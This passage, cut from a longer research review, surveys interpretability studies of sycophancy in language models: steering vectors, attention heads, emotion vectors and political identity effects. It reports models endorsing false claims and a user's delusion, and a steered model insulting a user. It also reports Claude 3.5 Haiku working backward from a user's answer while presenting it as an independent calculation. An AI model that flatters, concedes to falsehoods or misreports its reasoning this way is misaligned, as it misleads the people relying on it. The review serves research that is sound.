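Results were weaker on harder questions. Qwen3-30B agreed with 49.8% of the false claims in a set of common misconceptions, and steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction moved this only to 45.3% or 52.7%, depending on the sign. Steering along the praise direction changed it by 0.2 points. In long conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. The separation was less clear in how often the model changed its position, where steering towards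 sycophantic agreement added 0.14 changes and steering towards genuine agreement added 0.10.

### Why one "sycophancy vector" can still move both

These results are compatible with other research that has changed "sycophancy" as a whole with a single direction. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, defines its sycophantic persona as one that emphasises both praise and agreement, so a direction built from examples of that persona will contain some of each.

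A single vector that increases both praise and agreement is poor evidence that they have the same internal cause. Suppose praise lies along (1, 0) and agreement along (0, 1). Examples that mix the two give a direction of (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Adding this direction to the activations increases both, even though the praise and agreement directions are perpendicular and either could change alone.

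Perpendicular directions are also limited evidence of separate causes, because a model can represent two behaviours differently even if they have a common origin. Cough medicine can stop a cough and leave the nose running, even when a cold causes both symptoms. Similarly, steering along a praise direction may change praise but not agreement because it acts on a late step in producing praise, after a common cause has already had its effect.

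How the examples were made adds to this doubt. Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the praise into replies. Qwen3-30B's examples of sycophantic agreement were presumably not spontaneous either, because without steering the model almost never agreed with false claims on the filtered questions. The directions may partly represent what a finished reply contains rather than what would lead a model to write it.

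### The praise feature and the roses reply

If the separation also holds in Claude, a sycophantic praise feature is a poor explanation of sycophantic agreement. But when Templeton and colleagues clamped the praise feature on the roses prompt, Claude both praised the user and accepted the false claim. The reply opens with "Your new saying", which accepts the claim before any praise appears. This is evidence against the explanation that Claude agreed in order to be consistent with compliments it had already written. The remaining possibilities are that the clamp changed how later layers processed the user's message, or that it made Claude prepare a flattering reply, which would naturally begin by giving the user credit.

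*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* does not rule out either explanation. The researchers scored praise by having the model complete "you are" with a single adjective, in a prompt separate from the factual questions. They did not test whether praise and agreement affect each other within a freely written reply.

That scoring method also captures only praise of the person. In later work, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that most excessive praise was directed at what the user had produced, such as an argument or a decision. This kind of praise is closer to agreement, because it is harder for a model to call a proof flawless and then point out an error in it than to call someone brilliant and still correct their arithmetic. The roses reply contains both kinds, calling the saying brilliant and the user a genius.

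A simple way to separate the explanations would be to clamp the feature and ask the model whether the saying existed before the user thought of it, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. If the model still answered "yes", the false credit in the original reply probably depended on composing a compliment. If it answered "no", the feature would affect the factual judgement more directly.

### Divisions within agreement

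Agreement itself may have more than one cause. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, to tell whether the model was following the user or had its own preference. Buchan then steered the model away from agreement, using the difference between its activations when disagreeing and when agreeing.

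Steering reduced agreement by about 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by about 14% on true statements such as "the Earth is round", from a similar starting level. The model represented the two kinds of agreement in distinct regions of its activation space, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan had built the direction from agreement in general, mostly at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement were hard to tell apart in early layers. This may explain why their steering was more selective. Even when two behaviours can be told apart inside a model, a given direction may change both.

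In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the conversations they used, the model corrected a false claim or declined to take a side, and the user then pushed back. The directions for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

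Steering gave a matching result. In Gemma, either direction worked about equally well on both behaviours, while in Llama the direction for facts was much less effective on opinions, and vice versa. Using the two directions separately in Llama lowered the rate of giving in to 7% on opinions and 9% on facts, compared with 14% and 11% for a combined direction. The number of causes may therefore differ between models, so a result from Llama may not hold for Claude.

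Some models may have no usable linear direction for giving in under pushback. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports failing to find one.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found evidence for both separation and overlap in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure while it played three sycophantic characters: a warm one, an ingratiating one that flatters, and one that avoids conflict. From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier identified the character perfectly from the activations, while a language model that read only the replies was right 57.8% of the time.

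Each character had its own system prompt, so the classifier may have reached its perfect score by detecting traces of the prompt's wording. Accuracy was still 96.7% without those prompts, although the situations then differed. All three characters shared a dominant direction and relied on largely the same attention heads (components that copy information between token positions). Removing the character-specific directions had less than 7% of the effect of blanking out the whole layer.

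### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence for a shared cause in a production model comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper uses emotion words to describe patterns in the model's activity and behaviour, and does not claim that Claude feels anything.

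These directions are differences between average activations, not SAE features. The researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts, to reduce the influence of irrelevant properties of the text.

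The "loving" vector was active during the most sycophantic parts of ordinary, unsteered replies. One user said their late grandfather communicated by flickering the lights and controlling the television. The vector was strongly active when Claude wrote that the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, and less active when Claude began to explain how readily brains find patterns. Templeton and colleagues did not report activations from unsteered replies for their praise feature.

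Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, and subtracting any of them reduced it but made the replies harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness but had mixed effects on sycophancy, so sycophancy and harshness are not simply opposite ends of one scale.

In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations, and proposed a test with a sealed, dated painting. Adding "loving" made the model call the user's art "a profound gift" and ask what they would love to paint next. Subtracting "loving" made it reject the belief more bluntly than the unsteered model had. Subtracting "calm" made it swear at the user, say they were having a mental breakdown, and tell them in capital letters to see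 a psychiatrist.

The "loving" reply combines praise with acceptance of a delusion, as the roses reply did, even though the vector came from stories about love and not from examples of either behaviour. This supports the idea that a warm tone can produce both. But the evaluation didn't measure praise and agreement separately, so one of them may account for most of the increase in sycophancy. Steering also doesn't show how much of Claude's usual sycophancy depends on these vectors.

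There is some dispute about what such vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure with averages of word vectors, which don't reflect context, and reproduced the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded. The vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of that evidence, though directions built from stories scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "loving" vector may therefore partly represent the vocabulary of affectionate writing. That would make its name less accurate but wouldn't change the effects of steering with it.

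### Warmth as a character

A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, and further training makes it write as one particular assistant. If that assistant is eager to please, that trait might lead it to praise a poem, accept a bad argument and drop a correct answer when the user objects.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) offers the strongest evidence for this view. The researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the researchers instead trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points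 lower than the originals', so the training process alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors.

Two aspects of the study weaken the link between warmth and sycophancy. The warm models' error rate was also 6.8 points higher on questions with no stated belief or emotion, so much of the 11-point increase may reflect a general loss of accuracy. The researchers also counted validating language as part of warmth, and a model that learns to validate feelings could easily start validating claims.

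Work on personas adds some support. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with existing directions for roles that involve doubt or scrutiny, which were not designed to reduce sycophancy. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, these directions achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a purpose-built direction and preserved accuracy when the user was right. However, the role directions were largely independent of the sycophancy direction. In preliminary results on small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the sycophancy direction resembled extraversion more than any other personality trait tested.

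### Refusal and sycophancy features

Changing a model's sycophancy may also affect how readily it refuses harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that sycophancy vectors consistently point away from the direction associated with refusal, so steering towards sycophancy tends to weaken a model's safeguards. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing part of a sycophancy vector reduced this side effect while preserving the vector's effect on sycophancy. The vector therefore seems to combine at least two components that researchers can partly separate.

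In a small study posted on an online forum, a researcher looked for the same overlap among SAE features, using layers 7 to 25 of Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. For refusal and sycophancy separately, the researcher kept features whose directions resembled the behaviour's difference-of-means direction, then ranked them by attribution with integrated gradients. Refusal features had their largest effects around layer 11 and sycophancy features around layer 18. The two lists had no features in common at any layer, whether the researcher took the top 5, 10 or 20.

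This is weak evidence that the behaviours are independent. The lists were short, with at most nine features above the threshold in any reported layer, and the author had already filtered them by similarity to two different directions. The dictionaries also came from the base model, while the experiment used the version trained to follow instructions.

The sycophancy test added a sentence saying that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer, so it measured conformity to other AIs more than deference to a user. The top sycophancy feature also responded to mathematical and logical notation in neutral prompts. Even if refusal and sycophancy use different features, a feature for one in an early layer could affect a feature for the other in a later layer, and a comparison within each layer would miss this effect.

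### What would settle the dispute

The two views are compatible if they describe different stages of the model's computation. A warm or eager-to-please character could make both praise and agreement more likely, while separate directions in later layers control each behaviour. Steering one of the later directions would then change only one behaviour, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found, and steering towards "loving" could change both. This account fits the published results best, but no study has tested both stages in the same model.

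To test this directly, researchers could add the "loving" vector and measure activation along separate praise and agreement directions. If both activations rose, they could hold the praise activation at its usual value. If the compliments then disappeared but the model still endorsed the user's delusion, the two behaviours would have a common cause but arise through separate pathways. If holding either activation at its usual value stopped both behaviours, that would count against the claim that they are separate.

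The several-behaviours view would also be less plausible if ablating a praise feature at its natural strength made a model reject more false claims, including in one-word answers with no room for compliments. A null result in one model would not settle the question, because Baez and colleagues found very different geometry in Gemma and Llama.

If the one-character view is right, praise and agreement should rise and fall together when training changes a model's warmth. At least the strong form of this view would be wrong if warmer models gave more undeserved praise but, after controlling for their general loss of accuracy, accepted no more false claims. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm and cold models would suit this test because researchers could score their replies for praise without any new training.

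## Testing agreement with an opinion the user has stated

When a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)" and the model then answers B, an explanation has to show where the user's opinion enters the computation, what carries it there, and how it changes the answer. A feature that is active whenever a user favours B would not be enough, because any model that processes the sentence has to represent its content, even if it then gives a different answer.

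The most complete account so far covers small open models and does not use SAEs. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) follows a user's stated answer through Llama 3.1 8B, then repeats the work in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It tests sycophantic agreement on factual questions. Agreement with a user's views on questions that have no right answer may work differently.

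### Three versions of each question

The questions came from the science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU, and each had four options. Chen and colleagues wrote three versions of every question. Suppose the right answer is helium, which is option D:

- The plain version contains no opinion, and the model picks D.
- The opinion version adds that the user believes the answer is B, hydrogen. The model picks B.
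- The label-swapped version contains no opinion but exchanges the letters of the two options, so helium is now B. The model picks B.

Every version ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is its answer.

The opinion and the label swap both change the model's output from D to B, but only the opinion makes the answer wrong. Components that matter in both cases probably help the model find the letter for its answer, while those that matter only in the opinion version probably process the opinion.

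Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered the plain version correctly, still chose the right answer when they moved it to another letter or position, and agreed with at least one of the three wrong opinions. In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that met the first two conditions also met the third. If the model agreed with more than one wrong opinion, the researchers used the most effective. The study therefore shows how agreement arises in susceptible cases but provides little evidence of how common it is.

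### When the opinion takes effect

To locate the opinion, Chen and colleagues used patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. They copied the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the other two.

They measured the result in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the changed answer. The recovery at layer $l$ is

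$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. For example, if the values were 6 for the plain run, −2 for the opinion run and 4 after patching, the recovery would be (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

Patching the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because the output depends only on the vector there, so we look at the layer where recovery starts to rise. In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to rise around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token, in a form that influenced the answer, about five layers before the model retrieved an answer.

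The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, gave the same location for retrieval. Up to layer 16, each of the four options had a probability of about 25%. After that, the right answer became the most probable in the plain run, and the user's answer became the most probable in the opinion run. *When Truth Is Overridden* had reported a similar split in late layers. But the logit lens only detects information that is already in the form of an answer, so it did not detect the opinion arriving in the earlier layers.

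### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues separately patched the output of each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads at the last token. In the label-swapped run, the influential heads were concentrated in layer 17 and later. In the opinion run, heads in those layers and a group several layers earlier were influential.

Across the late heads, effects in the two runs were strongly correlated (0.85), so these heads seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Across the early heads, the correlation was only 0.26. Chen and colleagues call the influential early heads "opinion heads". Simple classifiers trained on these heads' outputs could identify the user's wrong answer well, but not the right answer.

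Patching the four strongest opinion heads reduced the share of answers that matched the user's from 100% to 13.5%. The researchers also tried ablation, which sets a head's whole output to zero. This is cruder than patching because it also removes anything else the head does. Ablating a single head raised accuracy on the opinion version by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain version by at most 6. Ablating a small set of heads removed most of the agreement, with little loss of accuracy on the plain version.

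The opinion was spread over more heads in the other two models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of answer retrieval | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| Agreement left after patching opinion heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) |
| Largest gain in accuracy from ablating one head, opinion version | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
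| Largest loss in accuracy from ablating one head, plain version | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

Someone who ablated one head at a time in Mistral or Gemma might wrongly conclude that none was very important.

The comparison researchers choose also affects which heads they find. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the heads most important for sycophancy in three small models tended to be important for lying too, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.93. Chen and colleagues point out that this work found its heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, and they think those heads probably track whether a statement is true, not what the user believes.

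### Other ways of stating an opinion

The opinion heads might simply copy the letter B. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing how the user expressed the opinion and ranking the heads again. In Llama, eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same in each of three variations:

- trivia questions with free-form answers and no letters
- conversations in which the user proposed a wrong answer only after the model had given the right one
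- opinions that described an answer without using any of its words, such as calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element"

The heads therefore carry something more abstract than a letter or a word. In another experiment, the researchers patched a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. If the head carried the content of the user's wrong answer, such as "Mars", the model should become more likely to say "Mars" in reply to the second question. Answer-retrieval heads had this effect, but the effect of opinion heads was only about a fifth as large. Opinion heads thus seem mainly to carry a reference, roughly "the answer stated earlier", which later layers resolve using the rest of the prompt.

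Most of these heads also exist in the base model, before any training as an assistant. The base model has no separate roles for a user and an assistant, so Chen and colleagues inserted a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)." Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the finished model. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the finished model, while the answer-retrieval heads had barely changed. Further training seems to have strengthened a tendency to use stated answers that the base model already had, even with no user to please.

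When the user objected without naming an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of Llama's ten strongest heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the new heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, and replacing their output with its value from before the objection helped restore that answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the original answer. They could not test this in Gemma because it changed its answer on only 12 questions.

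*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examined similar conversations in Gemma 3. It compared the 32 attention heads whose outputs best predicted sycophancy with the 32 that predicted it worst. The predictive heads attended mostly to the user's objection and to the model's own concession, such as "You are absolutely right!" In a freely written reply, conceding may therefore help cause the wrong answer that follows. A feature for agreeable phrases could affect such replies and still have no effect in a test where the model answers with a single letter.

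### How the opinion changes the answer

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied answer retrieval in four families of open models. They placed a short passage arguing for a wrong answer before the options. In each model, a few attention heads in the middle layers had most of the influence on the answer. In Llama 3, the most influential head was in layer 17.

Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it copies from each earlier token. Replacing the layer-17 head's attention pattern alone with the one from a run without persuasion raised the probability of the right answer by about 42 percentage points, compared with about 47 for replacing the head's entire output. Persuasion therefore works mainly by changing which option the head copies from.

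Sun and colleagues traced this change to a single direction in the vectors at the option tokens. Increasing an option's value along this direction made the heads attend to that option more and the model choose it more often. Earlier heads, which attended mainly to keywords in the persuasive passage, set this value.

The two studies found the user's influence at different tokens. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the persuasive text changes the vectors at the options, while Chen and colleagues found the opinion at the last token. The order of the text could explain the difference, because a token's vector can reflect only that token and the text before it. When the options follow a persuasive passage, their vectors can reflect it. When the user objects after the model has answered, the options come before the objection, so the objection can affect only later tokens. A search for relevant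 features should cover both the options and the tokens after them.

### What a dictionary for one layer can show

An attention head adds the following to the residual stream at the current token:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, W x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at an earlier token $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on that token, and $W$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. A residual-stream SAE receives the last token's vector only after the model has added this sum to it. The SAE's features may show that the user's opinion is now present at the last token, but they do not identify the head that copied the opinion, the token it came from, or the reason for the high attention weight.

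The layer also matters. Chen and colleagues did not use SAEs, but their results suggest what a dictionary might show at the last token in Llama:

| Layer of the dictionary | Information about the answer | Likely effect of ablating the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 | Little that affects the answer | Little change |
| 12 to 16 | A reference to the user's answer | The model returns to its own answer |
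| 17 and later | The answer the model will give | The model becomes less likely to give that answer, right or wrong |

These are predictions, and the boundaries would differ between models. Templeton and colleagues don't report comparable patching results that would show which row their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries belong in.

The relevant feature may also represent "the answer is B" or "someone has already stated an answer" rather than flattery, and its top examples might come from quizzes and exam keys. Consistent with this, researchers found features for multiple-choice answers but none for praise in the sycophancy vector from Phi-3 Mini. If so, ablating a praise feature would leave this kind of agreement unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues' separate directions for agreement and praise also suggest this.

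Researchers could test this directly with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They could run the plain and opinion versions through a dictionary for around layer 14, find the features whose activations differ at the last token, and set those features in the opinion run to their values from the plain run. If this reduced agreement about as much as patching the four heads did, the features would capture most of the opinion's influence at that layer. Repeating the test with praise features would show whether they contribute to agreement.

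### Working backwards from the user's answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides feature-level evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is a different kind of dictionary from a sparse autoencoder.

Where an SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP step and predicts the step's output:

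$$\text{SAE: } \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \approx x \qquad\qquad \text{transcoder: } \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

SAE features represent what is present at one point in the model, while transcoder features substitute for part of its computation. A cross-layer transcoder feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

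Researchers can use this dictionary to build an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose links are their estimated contributions to later features and to the output. Additional nodes represent the transcoder's errors, which nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run.

In one prompt, Claude had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude can't directly calculate such a cosine, but it wrote out a solution in which the cosine was 0.8. The graph for that step runs as follows:

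1. The user's suggested answer activates features for 4.
2. The 5 in the problem, together with the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" in Claude's own reply, activates features for 5 and for dividing by 5.
3. These features jointly activate others that represent 4 divided by 5 giving 0.8.
4. Those features activate features for writing an 8, and Claude gives 0.8 as the cosine.

Claude then multiplied 0.8 by 5 and got the user's answer. With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.76. The reply appears to confirm the user's result by calculation, but Claude had worked backward from that result to get 0.8.

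Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting each group of features. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude's answer away from 0.8. They usually inhibit features by clamping them to a negative multiple of their original activation, so the test may overstate how much the ordinary answer depended on each group.

Changing the user's suggested answer provides evidence that does not depend on clamping. Claude's reasoning arrived at whatever answer the user suggested. In a similar problem that used the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it always reached the correct answer, although the suggestion sometimes made it second-guess itself.

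The cosine example doesn't meet Vennemeyer and colleagues' definition of sycophantic agreement, because Claude could not have answered correctly without the hint. Using a user's figure may be reasonable when the model has nothing better. The fault is presenting that figure as an independent calculation.

The features in this account represent numbers and arithmetic, not flattery or a wish to agree. The graph does not explain why Claude used the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved, but they could not test this because their method held the attention patterns fixed. They also chose this example from their successes, and the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

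### Explaining the attention pattern

Four months later, Anthropic published a way to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained a residual-stream SAE for every layer of the model. An attention score, from which the model calculates the attention weight, depends on the vector $x_q$ at the current token and the vector $x_k$ at the earlier one. Replacing both vectors with their features splits the score into pairs:

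$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

$W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. The full version also includes terms for offsets and reconstruction errors. A large term in the sum indicates that feature $i$ at the current token and feature $j$ at the earlier token together increased the head's attention to the earlier token.

Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. "Correct answer" features were active at 1945 and increased attention to that option. The researchers changed Claude's answer by turning these features down at 1945 and up at one of the wrong dates.

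The case studies do not include a user's opinion, but adding one would be simple. If the user said the answer was 1776 before seeing the options, "correct answer" features might become active at 1776, and the opinion would then have affected how the model assessed the options. Or those features might stay active at 1945 while a different feature drew attention to 1776, in which case the model would have represented the right answer as correct and still given the user's. A flattery feature could be involved in either case, and this method could detect it.

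"Correct answer" features may not explain every multiple-choice answer. The online post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models on questions placed before or after their options. When the options come first, the model processes them before the question, so it cannot yet mark one as correct. The author concludes that the models need another mechanism, but cautions that the tests covered only heads with a direct effect on the answer, and that a circuit using "correct answer" features might work indirectly or through the same heads.

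### Following features through a model's reasoning

The experiments with opinion heads forced the model to answer immediately, but many current models reason at length first. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models, on factual questions and questions with no right answer. The models followed the user's suggestion more often on the questions with no right answer.

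Reasoning usually reduced agreement with the user. On factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B had originally answered correctly, a wrong suggestion from the user changed its answer 50.5% of the time without reasoning and 25.1% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a production model at the time, reasoning raised the rate from 8.1% to 17.2%.

Feng and colleagues divided the model's reasoning into ten parts and measured whether it favoured its original answer or the user's in each. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Over the course of the reasoning, the preference shifted towards the original answer when the model corrected an initially sycophantic answer, and towards the user's answer when it ended up agreeing. The model's level of agreement can therefore change after it has processed the prompt.

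They then looked for the same pattern in SAE features from Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched Neuronpedia's labels for "sycophantic". They say they took the 50 closest matches for each model, but their tables list only 33 features for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 20 for Gemma. They used one layer from each model, layer 19 in Llama, layer 20 in Gemma and layer 23 in Qwen.

For each model, the sample had 50 replies in which reasoning had corrected the sycophancy and 50 in which the final answer was sycophantic. Feng and colleagues divided each reply into 100 parts, added up each feature's activation within each part, and averaged across replies. In the corrected replies, activation was highest early on and fell sharply within the first half. In the sycophantic replies, it fell less or increased.

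This pattern resembles the tuned-lens result, but the choice of features makes it hard to interpret. A few labels fit well, such as "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery" in Qwen. Others fit less well, such as "Democratic", "presidential" and "tragic" in Llama, and features for sports fans and the word "follow" in Gemma. A keyword search like this would also miss a feature meaning "the answer is B", because its label would not suggest sycophancy.

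The topics of the replies may explain some of the difference. Models agreed more on questions without a right answer, many of which were everyday moral dilemmas, so the sycophantic group may contain more replies to such questions. A reply about whether a spouse should take the children to church will probably mention respect and relationships often, whether or not the model is deferring to the user. Four of the Llama features are labeled "respect". Feng and colleagues do not report balancing the two groups by type of question or comparing the selected features with randomly chosen ones.

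Feng and colleagues also scaled each feature separately, which hides whether its activation was ever large, and did not test whether changing a feature changed the answer. The layers they chose may also capture different stages of processing. In Chen and colleagues' measurements on short prompts, answer retrieval begins before layer 19 in Llama but well after layer 20 in Gemma. Feng and colleagues describe the SAE analysis as illustrative, not as independent evidence.

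A stronger version would select features by their behaviour instead of their labels. Researchers could give the model a question with and without the user's suggestion, add the same partial reasoning to both, and list the features whose activations differ. They could then rerun the version with the suggestion, set those features to their values from the run without it, let the model finish its reasoning, and count how often it returned to the answer it gives without the suggestion.

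## Testing agreement that depends on who the user says they are

In identity-conditioned agreement, the model's answer changes with who the user says they are, even though the user states no opinion. Chen and colleagues found attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion, but these heads can't fully explain the change because the prompt contains no opinion to copy.

A user's stated identity could change the model's answer in three ways. The model might infer the user's opinion from their identity and agree with it. It might treat expertise as evidence and give a claim more weight when a specialist makes it. Or it might adjust its tone to suit the user, so that a gentler reply looks like agreement even though its content is the same. A feature for the user's politics would matter mainly in the first case, and a feature for warmth mainly in the third.

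### Prompts that tell the routes apart

Suppose the model must answer yes or no to "Would a $15 minimum wage reduce employment in small towns?" before explaining. The table shows how the yes-or-no answer should change when a self-description is added to an otherwise identical prompt.

| Self-description | Inferred opinion | Expertise as evidence | Tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a lifelong conservative." | towards yes | no change | no change |
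| "I'm a lifelong progressive." | towards no | no change | no change |
| "I'm a labour economist", then a claim of yes or of no | towards the view the model expects of economists | towards whichever answer the economist gave | no change |
| "I'm new to economics", then the same claims | little change | little change, or less weight on the claim | no change |
| "I'm twelve years old." | little change | no change | no change, but a simpler or kinder explanation |

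The test needs some users to claim yes and others to claim no, because a model may expect economists to hold a particular view as well as give their claims extra weight. Suppose that saying the user is an economist moves the model's answer 30 points towards yes when the user claims yes, and 10 points towards no when the user claims no. The average of the two shifts, 10 points towards yes, is the effect of the expected view. Half the difference between them, 20 points, is the extra weight the model gives to an economist's claim.

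Researchers should score the model's explanation separately from its yes-or-no answer. They could also ask the model, in a new conversation, what each user probably thinks. If the model is agreeing with the views it expects each user to hold, its answers should shift toward those guesses.

### Political identity without a stated view

Early tests put the user's biography and beliefs in the same prompt. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 political dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment. Each prompt contained a user identity, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Three language-model judges scored each reply from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

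When users stated only their identity, all 13 models moved towards the position associated with it. Models that responded more to identity tended to respond less to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 showed a 15.8-point gap between the effects of right-leaning and left-leaning identities, but moved slightly away from stated opinions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 points for identities and 10.3 for opinions. A benchmark that tests only stated opinions would therefore miss much of Kimi's sycophancy.

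The most direct evidence that models infer a user's opinion from their identity comes from prompts in which the user's identity and stated opinion conflicted. When a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved to the right by 6.9 and 6.8 points. Neither deference to the user's claim nor a change of tone would produce this shift. However, the judges agreed less with each other on prompts that combined identity and opinion, so the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain.

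The prompts may also have encouraged the effect. They described each identity using a Pew Research Center typology and included the group's political profile, so the model did not have to infer everything from a label. The system prompt also said that the analysis was for a user with this background, which a model could reasonably take as a request to tailor it. A passing remark such as "I'm a conservative" might have a smaller effect.

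With both signals present, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, while the separate effects added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. We would expect this if models used both identity and opinion to form one estimate of what the user thinks, but also if there were a limit to how far their answers shift along the scale.

Identity-based shifts are harder to notice in the text. The judges found that 18% of replies treated one position as the only defensible one when the prompt included no information about the user. This rose to 30% when the prompt included the user's identity and 38% when it included the user's opinion.

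A prompt that doesn't say who the user is may not be a neutral baseline. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on standard political questionnaires, and suggested that they may partly have been accommodating the sort of person who would ask such questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Törnberg and Schimmel found less liberal bias in models when the user was explicitly conservative.

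### Claimed expertise and grammatical person

*When Truth Is Overridden* is the main evidence against the second route. The study tested seven small open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In every prompt with an opinion, the user favoured a wrong option chosen at random. Some users said only "I believe the right answer is" followed by a letter. Others first described themselves as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner in the question's subject. A third-person version attributed the description and the belief to someone else.

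When users gave an opinion without describing themselves, the models agreed with it on 63.7% of questions on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across the models. These rates include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so they do not measure sycophantic agreement alone. The table gives the rates, in percent, when users did describe themselves.

| Model | First person: beginner / intermediate / advanced | Third person: beginner / intermediate / advanced |
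|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 / 38.5 / 39.5 | 23.5 / 31.6 / 34.1 |
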